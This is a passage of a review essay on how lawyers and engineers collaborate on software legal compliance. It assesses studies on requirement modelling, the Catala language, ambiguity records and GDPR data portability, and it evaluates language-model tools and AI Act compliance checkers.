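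Siclari and colleagues conclude that not everyone needs to take part in every step. They had not divided the work clearly at the start, which led to frequent exchanges between the two teams. They advise others to hold a joint workshop first and write down who does what. But they also say the frequent exchanges helped the teams understand each other. A project that follows their advice may save time but lose some of that understanding.

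The article is the team's own account of a collaboration they consider successful. It does not compare the requirements with what lawyers or engineers working alone would have produced, so it is more useful as practical advice than as evidence that the method works.

### Asking lawyers in the way lawyers work

For *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), Mansi, Kim and colleagues worked for two years with American lawyers on the legal risks of medical AI. Two lawyers helped design the study and interpret the results, and eight others analysed seven imaginary cases. Lawyers learn not to give quick opinions about legal risk, so the researchers emailed each participant a case, asked for a written memo and held a 15-minute interview one or two weeks later. A developer who expects an immediate answer in a chat could easily mistake this caution for a lack of interest.

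In one case, a doctor uses an AI tool to translate a message for a patient into a language the doctor does not speak. The tool is supposed to remove personal health information before sending the text to an outside language model, but fails to. The lawyers had to say whom the patient could sue, how the doctor could respond and what the doctor should have done beforehand.

The lawyers wanted to know, for example, whether the hospital had required the doctor to use the tool. If the doctor chose to use it, the law expects the doctor to take more care to understand how it works. An engineer would be unlikely to think of this as a fact about the software, but it affects what the doctor needs to be told about it. The lawyers also expected patients to find it very hard to win such cases, because they would need to prove a kind of injury that the law recognises.

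Together with the two lawyers who helped design the study, the researchers turned these answers into advice for hospitals, which have the most influence because they buy the tools and decide how doctors use them. A hospital's contract could require the tool to measure errors that correspond to legally recognised harms. For example, a translation tool might get 98% of sentences right, but if the remaining 2% include medicine doses, the overall figure doesn't show the errors that could injure someone. A lawyer can say which injuries would support a claim, and an engineer can then count the relevant errors separately.

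This is a good example of legal knowledge changing what engineers measure. But the cases were imaginary, and ten lawyers' opinions on them cannot show whether hospitals that follow the advice will harm fewer patients or face fewer lawsuits.

### Testing with the regulator in the room

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a new product under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on the law. The AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Sandboxes bring together people who might otherwise meet only after something has gone wrong. The Act regulates the procedure but does not cover how these people should understand each other.

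Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, built a software tool to serve as a boundary negotiating artefact, which helps people from different professions work out what something means before they have a settled boundary object. The tool helps users choose tests from a catalogue to match their legal requirements. It then runs the tests, shows the results on a shared screen where everyone can comment, and produces a report.

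Numbers alone would not be enough. Landa-Oregi and colleagues point out that 99% accuracy in detecting objects may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for a car that has to detect pedestrians. The technical expert can measure the accuracy, but the company and the regulator have to discuss what it means for the product.

The researchers developed the tool in three rounds and collected informal feedback at events:

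| Round | Who saw it | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 10 people at a technology conference | Only the technical people really understood it |
| First prototype | 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop that included regulators | It was still too technical, and some companies could not classify their own system |
| Improved prototype | 30 people at a presentation and 40 in individual conversations | Technical and non-technical people liked it |

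After the second round, the team added a form for describing the system and checklists for companies that do not need technical tests. The team learned in only ten conversations that its original idea made no sense to regulators, which suggests that people who design compliance tools with engineers alone could find such problems with little effort.

The researchers have left a proper qualitative evaluation for later, and praise at a conference does not show that the tool would help a company and a regulator reach a better decision. The researchers also offer AI assessment services, so they stand to benefit from demand for such tools.

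### Is there really a gap to bridge?

People who write about lawyers and engineers often talk about "bridging the gap", a phrase Siclari and colleagues use in their subtitle. Ruster and Davis object to this metaphor in *The Gaps that Never Were* (2025), which draws on fieldwork with three AI start-ups. They argue that principles and practices are "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving" (quoted in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos), rather than on opposite sides of a gap. Ruster and Davis write about responsible AI in general, but their objection applies equally well to legal requirements.

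At the start-up, the developers' plans for debugging affected how the company met the logging requirement, and a later change to the product could reopen the question. RegCheck's lawyers and engineers also revised their requirements through repeated exchanges. The metaphor of a bridge fits these cases poorly because it suggests that someone carries the law across only once. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept this objection and describe governance as continuous negotiation, but they call their subject the "Last Mile" challenge, a term from parcel delivery that suggests even more strongly that somebody hands over a finished package.

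The objection is right about the process, and it matters in practice, because a company that thinks of collaboration as building a bridge may pay for one workshop and no follow-up. But "gap" is still a good word for some cases. The computer scientists in the bankruptcy experiment missed the ambiguity of "undue hardship" because they lacked knowledge that the legal experts had, not because they were negotiating the term's meaning with anyone.

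### Do engineers who work with lawyers know more?

Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, provide evidence from many more organisations. They surveyed people in the EU who work on machine-learning products, from data engineers to product managers, and analysed 185 complete responses from 24 countries. In separate questions, they asked which regulatory aspects of personal data processing, such as managing consent, respondents were familiar with and which they felt responsible for.

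| Average number of aspects | Works with a legal team | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar with | 3.81 | 1.94 |
| Feels responsible for | 2.40 | 1.26 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both). To estimate the typical difference, the researchers also compared every person who works with a legal team with every person who does not, and took the median difference. For familiarity, it was two aspects, with a 95% confidence interval of one to three. They report about the same for responsibility, which is surprising because the averages differ by only 1.14.

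The second row of the table adds less than it seems to, because people were asked about responsibility only for aspects they already knew, so those who knew more could also claim more. Dividing the averages gives roughly 63% for people who work with legal teams and 65% for the others, which suggests that both groups feel responsible for a similar share of what they know. Contact with lawyers may therefore be associated with greater awareness but not with more willingness to take responsibility.

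A survey taken at a single point in time cannot establish that working with legal teams "equips" practitioners to anticipate requirements, or that such collaboration is "transformative", as Wang and colleagues write. Respondents in healthcare averaged 4.5 aspects and those in the public sector and justice 4.4, compared with 2.1 in retail and 1.8 in manufacturing. A hospital has stricter rules to follow, so it probably gives its data scientists more privacy training and employs more lawyers for them to work with. The training could then explain the difference even if the lawyers taught them nothing. Respondents in larger companies, which are more likely to have a legal department, also tended to be more involved in compliance.

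Causation could also run the other way, since an engineer who knows that consent is a legal matter has a reason to call a lawyer. Wang and colleagues are more careful about a similar result elsewhere in the survey. People whose teams took steps to represent groups fairly in their data were also more likely to report problems with bias (a correlation of about 0.58). The researchers warn that this does not mean the steps are ineffective, because teams probably adopt them where bias is already a problem. Similarly, companies may send lawyers to the teams that already have legal problems.

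The survey also has weaknesses. The researchers sent it to contacts in more than 50 organisations, asked them to pass it on and advertised it in online communities. Almost 30% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Respondents reported their own familiarity with the rules, and the researchers didn't test their knowledge or check whether their systems complied.

The researchers' easiest recommendation to carry out is to give every machine-learning project a named legal contact, whom the team can ask without a formal procedure. This seems worth trying despite the weak evidence, since some of the developers Horstmann and colleagues interviewed asked for it. Naming a contact will probably not be enough, because many developers in the laboratory study were afraid of bothering the expert.

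### How often does research involve both professions?

Researchers who propose ways to make software comply with the law rarely report working with both engineers and lawyers. The *Systematic Mapping Study on Requirements Engineering for Regulatory Compliance of Software Systems* (Kosenkov, Elahidoost et al., 2024) covers 280 papers published from 2017 to 2023, selected from 6,914 found in four academic databases. Only 38 of the 280 (13.6%) considered involving both software engineers and legal experts.

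That figure is generous, because Kosenkov and colleagues included papers that mentioned legal experts' involvement without giving details or only planned it. They also counted compliance officers, data protection officers and regulators as legal experts. Even so, more papers (58) described interaction between different kinds of experts as a problem than reported or planned involving legal experts.

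The 13.6% is a share of research papers, not of companies that involve both professions. It helps explain why there is so little evidence on whether collaboration works. Kosenkov and colleagues also found that researchers mostly tested their proposals on examples of unrealistic size, so even the papers that involved lawyers may provide little evidence about a large product with years of old code.

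In his review, Ruohonen found no robust evidence that engineers lack legal knowledge, the premise of the usual argument for collaboration. He recalls an older criticism of software engineering as "folklore turned into facts" and asks whether better education might do more good than another tool.

Ruohonen did this quick review alone. He selected papers by searching for the phrase "legal requirement" and reading the sentences around it, so he could have missed evidence in papers that used other words. The experiments with students and recent graduates, for example, do suggest that many programmers misread legal texts. Ruohonen recommends surveying people in industry as a first step. The survey by Wang and colleagues partly does this, but a person who ticks "familiar" next to "consent management" may still not know when the law requires consent.

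## How can legal knowledge be recorded so that both professions can use it?

A lawyer and an engineer may agree on what a provision means for their product, but this doesn't help anyone else until one of them writes it down, and the two of them may forget it themselves. *Privacy by Design* (Kosenkov, Zabardast and colleagues, 2025) quotes a project manager as saying that some time after every finished project, "you forget why you did it". Developers without legal knowledge then need a huge effort to work out the reasons again.

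Only one of the 12 people they interviewed, from eight companies, used a dedicated tool for GDPR compliance. The others talked to legal experts, reused checklists from customers and vendors, or relied on the requirements in their contracts. Most written interpretations are ordinary prose, like the templates and tables in the large enterprises or RegCheck's list of sentences with their legal sources. Researchers have proposed more structured records:

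| Kind of record | What people write down | Who writes it | Who can check it | What happens when the law changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | What the law means for the company's products | Usually a legal expert | Anyone who reads it | Nothing, until somebody edits the page |
| Linked concepts | Legal concepts, system concepts and the links between them | Legal experts and engineers, each for their own part | Each profession its own part, but few people the links | Legal experts revise their part and follow the links to the requirements |
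| Diagrams with formal rules | A diagram of the law's concepts and rules in a formal language | Software modellers, with corrections from lawyers | Lawyers the diagrams, software the rules | Modellers look up the rules that refer to the amended article |
| Statute beside code | Each paragraph of the law with the code for it | A programmer, with a lawyer as reviewer | Both, after some training | They edit the code next to the amended paragraph |
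| Notes on ambiguity | Unclear passages and why they are unclear | Developers | Lawyers and auditors | Somebody has to read the notes again |

### Keeping legal concepts apart from system concepts

Engineers who analyse laws often use categories that mean little to a lawyer. In *Vision for an Artefact-based Approach to Regulatory Requirements Engineering*, Kosenkov, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues (2021) give the example of "actor". In the GDPR, this label covers both the data subject (the person the data describe) and the supervisory authority (the regulator that enforces the rules). It also doesn't match the engineer's idea of a user, because someone who walks past a security camera is a data subject but never uses the software.

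One proposal is for legal experts to model the law and engineers to model the requirements, each with their own concepts but within a common framework. A legal expert might mark "controller" as a subject of law, meaning someone who can have rights and duties, and "personal data" as an object of law. The engineers describe users, functions and databases as usual. This should make lawyers more willing to accept and maintain the legal model, because it contains everything they consider relevant. Somebody then has to link the two models, which is the hard part.

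Kosenkov, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues (2024), in *On Developing an Artifact-based Approach to Regulatory Requirements Engineering*, turned this idea into a model called AM4RRE, after discussions with four legal researchers over about a year. The legal researchers objected to methods that treat interpretation as a series of steps. A lawyer who learns halfway through a project that an app handles health data may have to consider another law, and a change of design can reopen a question that seemed settled. An artefact-based approach therefore prescribes what the records must contain and leaves the order of work fairly open. AM4RRE has five layers:

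- the regulatory context, meaning which laws and guidelines apply and which of them takes precedence
- the regulatory demands, meaning what those texts require and of whom
- the context of the system, including the organisation and the people it affects
- the requirements
- the system itself

The links between layers can prompt questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Suppose the engineers list "customers" among those the system affects. Only a human being can be a data subject, so the legal expert needs to know whether these customers are people or companies. AM4RRE has a field for this, and leaving it blank makes it easier to notice that the question hasn't been discussed.

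The legal layers do not depend on any one product, so a company could reuse them in its next project with little or no help from a legal expert. When the law changed, an expert would in principle have to update them only once. This is attractive for a company with few lawyers, but it also worried some of the researchers who reviewed the model. Five of them, who had not taken part in the earlier discussions, each spent about an hour reviewing it. The three with legal backgrounds agreed that it could make up for some missing legal knowledge. But one feared that "something can get lost", and another that people would treat the model as a substitute for the law. Because the model cannot show how a court might decide, a team that relied on it in this way could follow its own records correctly and still break the law.

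This review involved only researchers, who looked at the model in general and did not apply it to a particular law or product.

### Can practitioners use the approach?

The 2025 study tried a simpler version, with three concepts, on people who work in companies. A target is something the law addresses, such as a store of personal data. A control is what the company uses to deal with the target, such as a service that lets people see their data. A criterion is a property that makes a target or control legally acceptable, such as a specified purpose. The user marks these in the text of the GDPR, then assigns each to the requirements if it still needs interpretation, or to the system if it is concrete enough to build. A legal expert can then see which items still need a decision.

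Nine of the interviewees received a handout with examples and marked excerpts from Articles 13 and 15, which cover the information people must get and their access to their data. Kosenkov and colleagues compared the results with ten marks made by the first author, who has a law degree. That gave 90 chances to agree:

| Result | Number of marks |
|---|---|
| Correct passage and concept | 19 |
| Correct passage, wrong concept | 11 |
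| Inexact passage, correct concept | 8 |
| Inexact passage, wrong concept | 23 |
| Missed | 29 |

Small differences in wording led to mistakes. Four participants correctly marked "the purposes of the processing" in Article 15, but none correctly marked the same idea in Article 13, which words it as "the purposes of the processing for which the personal data are intended". Each participant also marked between one and seven passages that the first author had not.

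"Correct" here means that a participant agreed with one person, and another lawyer might have marked the articles differently. Still, 29 missed passages are too many to attribute to differences in judgment. None of the nine participants had a legal job title, so the trial does not show whether lawyers would find the method easier.

The same people then rated the approach highly, with median scores of 5 out of 5 for capturing legal knowledge and for making the specification transparent, and 4 for traceability. They gave these scores directly to the researchers, just after seeing the first author's solutions, which may have made them generous. But the high scores are compatible with their mistakes, because a finished model can be useful to someone who could not have produced it. A company that adopts the approach would therefore do better to have a trained specialist mark the law and have developers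 only read the result.

When the first author applied the method to the whole GDPR, it produced 15 requirements and 13 system components. Earlier methods produced at most 13 requirements and ten components. But the list left out accountability, the duty to be able to demonstrate compliance, which was the basis of the Danish regulator's case against Danske Bank. One participant, an architect, also pointed out that the model does not cover the "Why?".

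### Diagrams that lawyers could follow

In *Model Driven Engineering for Data Protection and Privacy* (2020), Torre, Alferez and colleagues set out to describe the GDPR precisely enough for software to check compliance with it. They drew class diagrams, in which boxes stand for concepts such as "consent" and "purpose" and lines show how they relate. They also wrote 35 rules in the Object Constraint Language (OCL), a formal language for conditions that must always hold. One rule requires a parent to give consent on behalf of a child.

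The researchers drafted the model and legal experts corrected it, in four rounds of about two weeks each. Most of the corrections relied on conventions and guidance outside the GDPR, so the researchers could not have found those mistakes by rereading the regulation. For example, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one lead regulator, and the GDPR alone does not fully explain how to determine which one.

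The legal experts learned to read the diagrams fairly easily, especially once the researchers hid some of the technical detail. But they found OCL "challenging and intimidating", and ordinary mathematical logic was no better.

Torre and colleagues then described each constraint in plain English, but this was still not enough, because they had split some legal rules into several constraints. Article 8, on children's consent, had become three: one for the parent's consent, one for the age limit (16, unless a country lowers it to as little as 13), and one for proof that the adult is responsible for the child. A lawyer who knows Article 8 well may not recognise it when it is split up this way.

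Two tables made review possible. The first listed each rule in English with its article and the matching constraint. The second listed 20 points on which national law can differ and explained how to adapt the model. If a country changed its age limit, an analyst could look up the entry for Article 8 and find what to edit. However, the analyst adapts a separate copy of the general model for each organisation, so analysts would presumably have to repeat any later correction to the general model in every copy.

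A lawyer who reads the tables checks the English, but the computer runs the code, and the researchers do not discuss the risk that the two differ. According to the table, a company whose data cannot identify anyone does not have to provide rights such as access. The published code instead requires that people have no such rights when they *are* identifiable. This may be a slip in preparing the appendix, but a lawyer who approved the English would have had no reason to suspect it. Testing an example would have exposed the error without the lawyer having to learn OCL. The lawyer could describe an identifiable customer who asks for access, and the programmer could run the rule on that customer.

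Torre and colleagues developed the model with their legal experts and used an imaginary company to show how to adapt it. They logged each adaptation but not the reasons for it, which they list as one of the problems still to solve.

### Statute and code on the same page

The programming language Catala puts the law and the code in one document, which avoids separate tables. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed it after studying how French government agencies build software that applies the law. Agency lawyers write a long prose explanation of the statute, and programmers code from this explanation, often without looking at the statute. In interviews at one large agency, the researchers learned that the explanation is often ambiguous and that programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers.

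In Catala, each paragraph of the law appears next to the code that implements it. This is hard to do because laws usually state a general rule first and the exceptions later, while programs usually deal with special cases first. Under US tax law, for instance, people who sell their main home can keep up to $250,000 of the gain tax-free if they owned it and lived there for at least two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs raise the limit to $500,000 for some married couples and withdraw the benefit from anyone who used it for a different sale in the previous two years. A programmer would normally rearrange these rules, but Catala lets the code for each exception stay beside its own paragraph and works out which rule prevails. If Congress raised the $500,000 limit, the number to change would be next to the amended text.

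Merigoux and colleagues expect a programmer, not the lawyer, to write the code while the lawyer watches, asks questions and compares it with the statute. The lawyer still has to make legal decisions, such as how many days "two years" means, because Catala measures periods in days. The work is slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of the section on home sales, which a lawyer on the project considered one of the hardest in the tax code.

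To test whether lawyers could review such code, the researchers reversed one comparison in part of it, replacing "at most" with "at least" or vice versa, and showed that part to 18 French law students who had never programmed. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but it is also a little alarming that the other five would have certified incorrect code. The students did not know American tax law, and an experienced tax lawyer might do better.

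In a larger trial on French family benefits, the team coded the rules from 27 articles of the social security code and compared the program with the official online simulator. Their test cases showed no differences, but when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it ignored an exception to the income cap for families with one child in overseas territories. The simulator's developers corrected the error after the team reported it.

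Like other law written as code, Catala works best for calculations such as taxes and benefits. A person would still have to decide whether security measures are "appropriate". The researchers proved mathematically that the main steps in translating Catala into executable code are correct. The proof rules out some technical errors, but it cannot show that the programmer and the lawyer understood the statute.

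### Writing down what is unclear

Kempe (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance within the Software Industry*, asks developers to record their doubts before they write any requirements. For each unclear passage, the developer makes an entry with six parts:

- the words in question
- the type of ambiguity, such as vagueness or missing detail
- why the developer finds them unclear
- how much the answer affects the design, from 1 to 5
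- whether the legislators may have been imprecise on purpose
- whether the team could build something without an answer

The developer then arranges the entries in a diagram and shows it to a lawyer or another expert. The lawyer can answer an entry about two words, with a severity of 5, more easily than a general complaint that the GDPR is vague.

Kempe tested this on 11 graduate students, most of whom had experience as software developers. They analysed Article 17 of the GDPR, on the right to have data deleted. One student marked "legitimate grounds" because people could interpret it differently. All 11 completed their own diagrams, and two of the three groups agreed on a joint one. The students struggled to understand the article, to choose between types of ambiguity and to agree with one another. Kempe considers these difficulties useful because they show a lawyer what needs explaining.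 That is convincing if a lawyer sees the entries, but no lawyer did in this study.

Six software practitioners with auditing experience later discussed the method in focus groups, and five considered it useful. They thought it could show an auditor that a company had made a serious effort to understand its duties. They based their views on a presentation and had not used the diagrams in an audit.

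The analysis takes time at the start of a project, when managers may be impatient for code. In a separate survey, Kempe asked 41 people in the software industry whether their organisation spends a lot of time analysing legal requirements up front. Respondents who were confident in their organisation's compliance gave an average score of 4.08 out of 5, compared with 1.93 for the others. These are opinions about employers, so they do not show that early analysis prevents mistakes.

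Kempe's entries record the question, but a new developer also needs the answer. Torre and colleagues say a record of reasons should contain the problem, the options, the provisions that people consulted and the arguments that settled the matter. If Kempe's entries also included these details and the name of the person who approved the decision, developers could still find the reasons for it after the people who worked them out had left.

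Written doubts of this kind could also be disclosed in an American lawsuit, but Kempe argues that evidence of careful analysis can protect a company against accusations of negligence. Whether the doubts help or hurt the company probably depends on whether anybody replied to them, because an entry with a severity of 5 that nobody has answered for two years would look worse than no entry.

### An illustration: moving to another running app

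A hypothetical running app asks users for their weight, records their routes and heart rate through a watch, and calculates a fitness score. It processes all of this with their consent. A user wants to move to a competitor and asks for the data under Article 20 of the GDPR, the right to data portability.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | People may receive the data they have "provided" to a company in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", if the company processes the data automatically and on the basis of consent or a contract. |
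| Open questions | Have users "provided" only what they type, or also what the watch records? What about the score? |
| Regulators' guidelines | "Provided" covers data that people enter and data that a company observes as they use a service or device. It does not cover what the company infers from those data. |
| Chosen reading | Include weight, routes and heart rate. Leave out the fitness score. |
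| Approved by | In-house lawyer and lead engineer, with the date. |
| Requirement | Within 24 hours of confirming the user's identity, the system shall supply a JSON file with all data labelled "entered" or "observed" and none labelled "inferred". |
| Test | Create an account with a known weight, route, heart rate and score. Request the file, open it in another program and compare. |
| Evidence | The dated test report, the list of labelled fields, and a log of requests and replies. |
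| Reopen when | A developer adds a type of data, the company changes its legal basis, or a court or the regulators reinterpret "provided". |

The EU's data protection regulators adopted these guidelines in 2016 and revised them in 2017, and the EDPB later endorsed them. They are not binding, so the entry keeps them separate from the text of the law. The company chose the 24-hour limit itself; Article 12(3) allows a month. The entry should show this so that a later developer who finds the limit inconvenient can see that the law does not require it.

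The app does not keep every heartbeat, because it smooths the readings to remove errors from the watch. Whether the smoothed figures are still observed data, or the company has now inferred them, is a question that would come up only if the engineer spoke to the lawyer. The guidelines mention the heartbeat from a wearable device as raw data, but they do not settle this point. The two decide to include the figures, because smoothing only corrects the measurement, while the score is a judgment about the user. They record that reason so that a colleague who later has to classify "average pace" can apply it too.

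The user can still ask for the fitness score under the right of access (Article 15), which covers all personal data. A developer who read only the portability entry might withhold the score whatever the request, so that entry should link to the one on the right of access.

More formal records can hide this kind of choice. The list of system components in the 2025 study includes "data portability", from which an engineer would know to build an export function but not what to put in the file. Torre and colleagues' rule for Article 20 is more detailed and requires that the company collected the data "directly" from the person. That sounds like "provided", but if another firm made the watch and the readings reach the app through that firm's servers, a programmer could reasonably conclude that the app did not collect them directly and leave them out. As coded, the rule also seems to allow the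 transfer only if the company collected all the data directly, so the fitness score could block the export of everything else.

### How do the links stay up to date?

Six months later, a developer adds sleep data from the watch. If the build (the automatic process that turns source code into a finished program) rejects any field without a label, the developer has to choose one. The engineer can set up this check in an afternoon, and it works even if the developer has never heard of Article 20.

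Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, proposes a more general version for safety-critical software. Teams usually keep the links between requirements and code in separate documents, where they "degrade silently" as the code changes. Schlathölter would put the links in the code. When a requirement changes, developers get a warning, and the build later fails if they have not responded. This is one researcher's proposal, but the principle suits long-lived legal requirements.

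If a court ruled that fitness scores count as "provided" after all, the build would still succeed and every test would still pass, because the ruling would not change the recorded requirement. The software could warn the developers only after someone heard about the ruling, found the entry and changed the chosen reading.

Researchers have paid little attention to that first link, from regulation to requirement. *SoK* (2026), a review of traceability research, lists it only once and names regulatory compliance as a gap. The count probably understates the research, since the review also lists the familiar link from source code to test code only once.

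The people in Kosenkov and colleagues' 2025 interviews differed on which links they wanted. A technical lead and an architect cared most about the link between requirements and the system, and thought the link between the GDPR and the system was a matter for lawyers. A marketing specialist thought the GDPR link was more important because it shows whether the finished product complies. Another interviewee said it was hard to find anyone who could check the links, because people with legal knowledge often do not know the technology and technical people find the law very hard to read.

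The lawyer and the engineer can each check part of an entry, so a company does not need one person who can check everything. In the running app's entry, the lawyer can compare the chosen reading with the law and the guidelines, then see from the exported file that the score is missing. The engineer can check that the code meets the requirement. Both can read the requirement and the test, so each can notice when the other has misunderstood something.

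This suggests that the legal interpretation and the reasons for it belong in prose, while the labels, time limits and tests belong in a form that software can check. Software can find an unlabelled field or a missed deadline in thousands of lines of code, which no lawyer would do by hand. Prose lets lawyers take part, whereas a lawyer who cannot read the formal version may approve a rule that does the opposite of what its description says. But a page about the Privacy Shield looks the same the day after a court strikes it down, so a named person should review the prose on a fixed date.

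Doing even this for every provision of the GDPR would be a lot of work, and the studies did not measure the cost of maintaining such records or follow one through a change in the law. A small company could start with the places where a developer had to choose a number or decide which data to include, because those choices are already in the code, even if no one has written down the reasons.

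## Can software do the translating?

Large language models can answer a legal question in seconds, and developers already ask them about privacy. They could help lawyers and engineers by explaining a law, turning it into requirements or tests, or checking whether a system complies. Mistakes matter more in some of these tasks than others. A developer can learn something from an incomplete explanation, but a team may stop working on compliance altogether if a model wrongly classifies its system as compliant.

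### Explaining the law to developers

*GDPRShield* (Wijesundara, Warren and Arachchilage, 2025) proposes a tool for developers in small and medium-sized companies, which often cannot afford a privacy expert. The developer enters a user story, a one-sentence requirement that states who wants to do what, and why. A language model (the paper suggests GPT-4) corrects the grammar and format. The tool then highlights vague terms and prompts the developer to clarify them.

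In one example, a delivery driver needs access to "user locations", which could mean a home address or just a city. If the developer specifies that the app reads customers' GPS coordinates in real time during delivery hours, the software can look up the relevant GDPR articles in a database, and a second model writes an explanation of how to comply and why. The developer also sees real cases of companies breaking the same articles.

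The request for clarification is the most promising part of the design, because it gets a fact from the developer before the software explains any law. The real cases would need careful checking, because a tool that relied on news articles could present a proposed fine, such as Danske Bank's, as final.

Wijesundara and colleagues had not yet built GDPRShield when their paper appeared in May 2025, so nobody had evaluated it. They planned to give developers a questionnaire about their attitudes to privacy before and after they used the tool. The answers could show whether developers came to care more about privacy, but not whether they understood the law or wrote compliant software. Better attitudes may also change little if developers lack the autonomy to act on them, as many engineers in Bednar and colleagues' survey did.

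### Turning food-safety rules into tests

There is more evidence on requirements. In *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025), two language models turned 30 Canadian food-safety provisions into Gherkin specifications. Gherkin is a format that describes how a system should behave in steps beginning with "Given", "When" and "Then". For example, "Given a dried whole egg product, When someone analyses it, Then it must contain no more than 5% water." Developers can link these steps to automated tests, and lawyers can read them without learning a formal language.

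The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and each wrote one specification per provision. Ten students at the University of Ottawa, who knew Gherkin and had experience with software tests, rated 12 specifications each in February and March 2025. Two students rated every specification, which gave 120 assessments:

| Criterion | Ratings in the top two of five categories |
|---|---|
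| Clear | 100% |
| Relevant to the provision | 95% |
| Complete | 94.2% |
| One purpose per scenario | 93.4% |
| Saves time | 91.7% |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the models.

The students' written comments were less favourable. Of 105 comments, 64 pointed out possible problems. Eight described legal requirements that were missing entirely, 13 described missing clauses, and another 16 concerned content that was off-topic or that the model had made up.

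One provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The specification the model generated turned this legal assumption into a physical condition, requiring the system to refuse any measurement until the liquid was actually at 20 °C. Both students who rated it considered this implausible, and one pointed out that the system could calculate what the volume would be at that temperature.

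Another provision covers food made entirely abroad. If the label names the Canadian company responsible, the words "Imported by" or "Imported for" must come before the name, in English and French, unless the label shows where the food comes from. The generated specification left out these words and instead required the label to name the company. A program built from it would accept labels that break the rule and reject some that comply.

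Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most dangerous kind of error, because the software can pass all its tests and still break the law. Reviewers are more likely to notice an invented warning message than a missing clause. The researchers recommend using the models for first drafts and having people check the results.

The high ratings are weak evidence that the specifications were legally correct, because none of the raters took part as a legal expert and there was no agreed correct version to compare with. The students also only estimated the time saved. Food-safety rules contain many exact limits, such as 5% water, which are easier to turn into tests than a requirement for "appropriate" security measures.

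Newer models would probably leave out fewer clauses. But reviewers who rarely find a mistake may check less carefully, and a fluent draft can be convincing even when it is wrong. Most of the law students who were ready to certify Catala code had missed the error in it, even though they had only a short passage to read.

### Do models agree with legal experts?

Assessing one AI system under the AI Act costs about €7,500 by some estimates, so companies have good reason to want software that can do it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely ten language models from 2024 and 2025 matched the judgments of legal experts.

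Real technical documentation is usually confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about imaginary high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or hiring. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, logs, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers told the model to make about two-thirds of the systems violate the relevant article.

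Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers then assessed the excerpts. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely to comply), and the researchers compared the models' scores with the median. Agreement is 1 if the scores match perfectly and 0 if they match no better than chance:

| Model | Agreement with the experts' median | Average difference in points |
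|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.60 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.78 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, was too lenient, giving a higher score than the median in 54% of cases and a lower one in only 2%. Asking another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be "harsh" and "critical" made it less lenient but reduced its overall agreement with the experts.

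The experts did not always agree with each other either. Their agreement was 0.651 on a different measure, where 1 is also perfect. One excerpt about credit scoring got scores of 1, 5 and 5. One expert's scores were about 0.9 points too low on average, and another's were 0.6 points too high. The best models were therefore probably closer to the median than the strictest expert was. A company that consulted only that expert might have received less typical advice than Gemini would have given.

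These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable. A higher score would also be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the "correct" answer is the median of three people's answers, and those people sometimes disagreed completely.

The benchmark also leaves out the hardest part of many real assessments, which is checking whether the documentation matches the system. Its imaginary systems exist only in their documentation, so the documentation cannot be wrong about them. A real document might state that a manager checks every staff rota when nobody does, and a lawyer and a model could both conclude from it that the system complies. Compliance professionals told Marino and colleagues that assessments often involve long discussions between legal teams, technical staff and regulators. The models in the benchmark answered once and could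 not ask questions.

### Twelve AI Act compliance checkers

Many companies will first try a free online tool. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these, chosen from an initial 45. Eight were questionnaires, two were chat assistants, and two analysed technical material such as a model's test results or documentation. The European Commission provides one of the questionnaires. Another, run by a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

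Only the two chat assistants used AI, and one of them mostly followed a script. The study is therefore largely about questions and rules that people wrote, and a better language model will not fix badly worded questions.

The researchers first checked which of 18 selected articles of the Act each tool covered:

| Subject | Tools that covered it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 |
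| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 |
| Telling people about AI (Article 50) | 9 |
| Duties of providers (Article 16) | 6 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 6 |
| Duties of deployers (Article 26) | 5 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) | 4 or 5 for each article |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | 3 |
| Registration (Article 49) | 3 |

None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered Articles 9 to 15, which require most of the engineering work. This omission may be reasonable for some of the tools, which are meant only to classify a system. A few questions may be enough for classification, but checking data governance or human oversight requires evidence about how the company works.

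In the second part of the study, the researchers entered six imaginary cases into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. The cases ranged from software that recognises employees' emotions, which the Act prohibits at work with narrow exceptions, to a spam filter. All eight gave a risk level and listed duties, but only four established whether the user was a provider, a deployer or something else, even though the duties depend on that.

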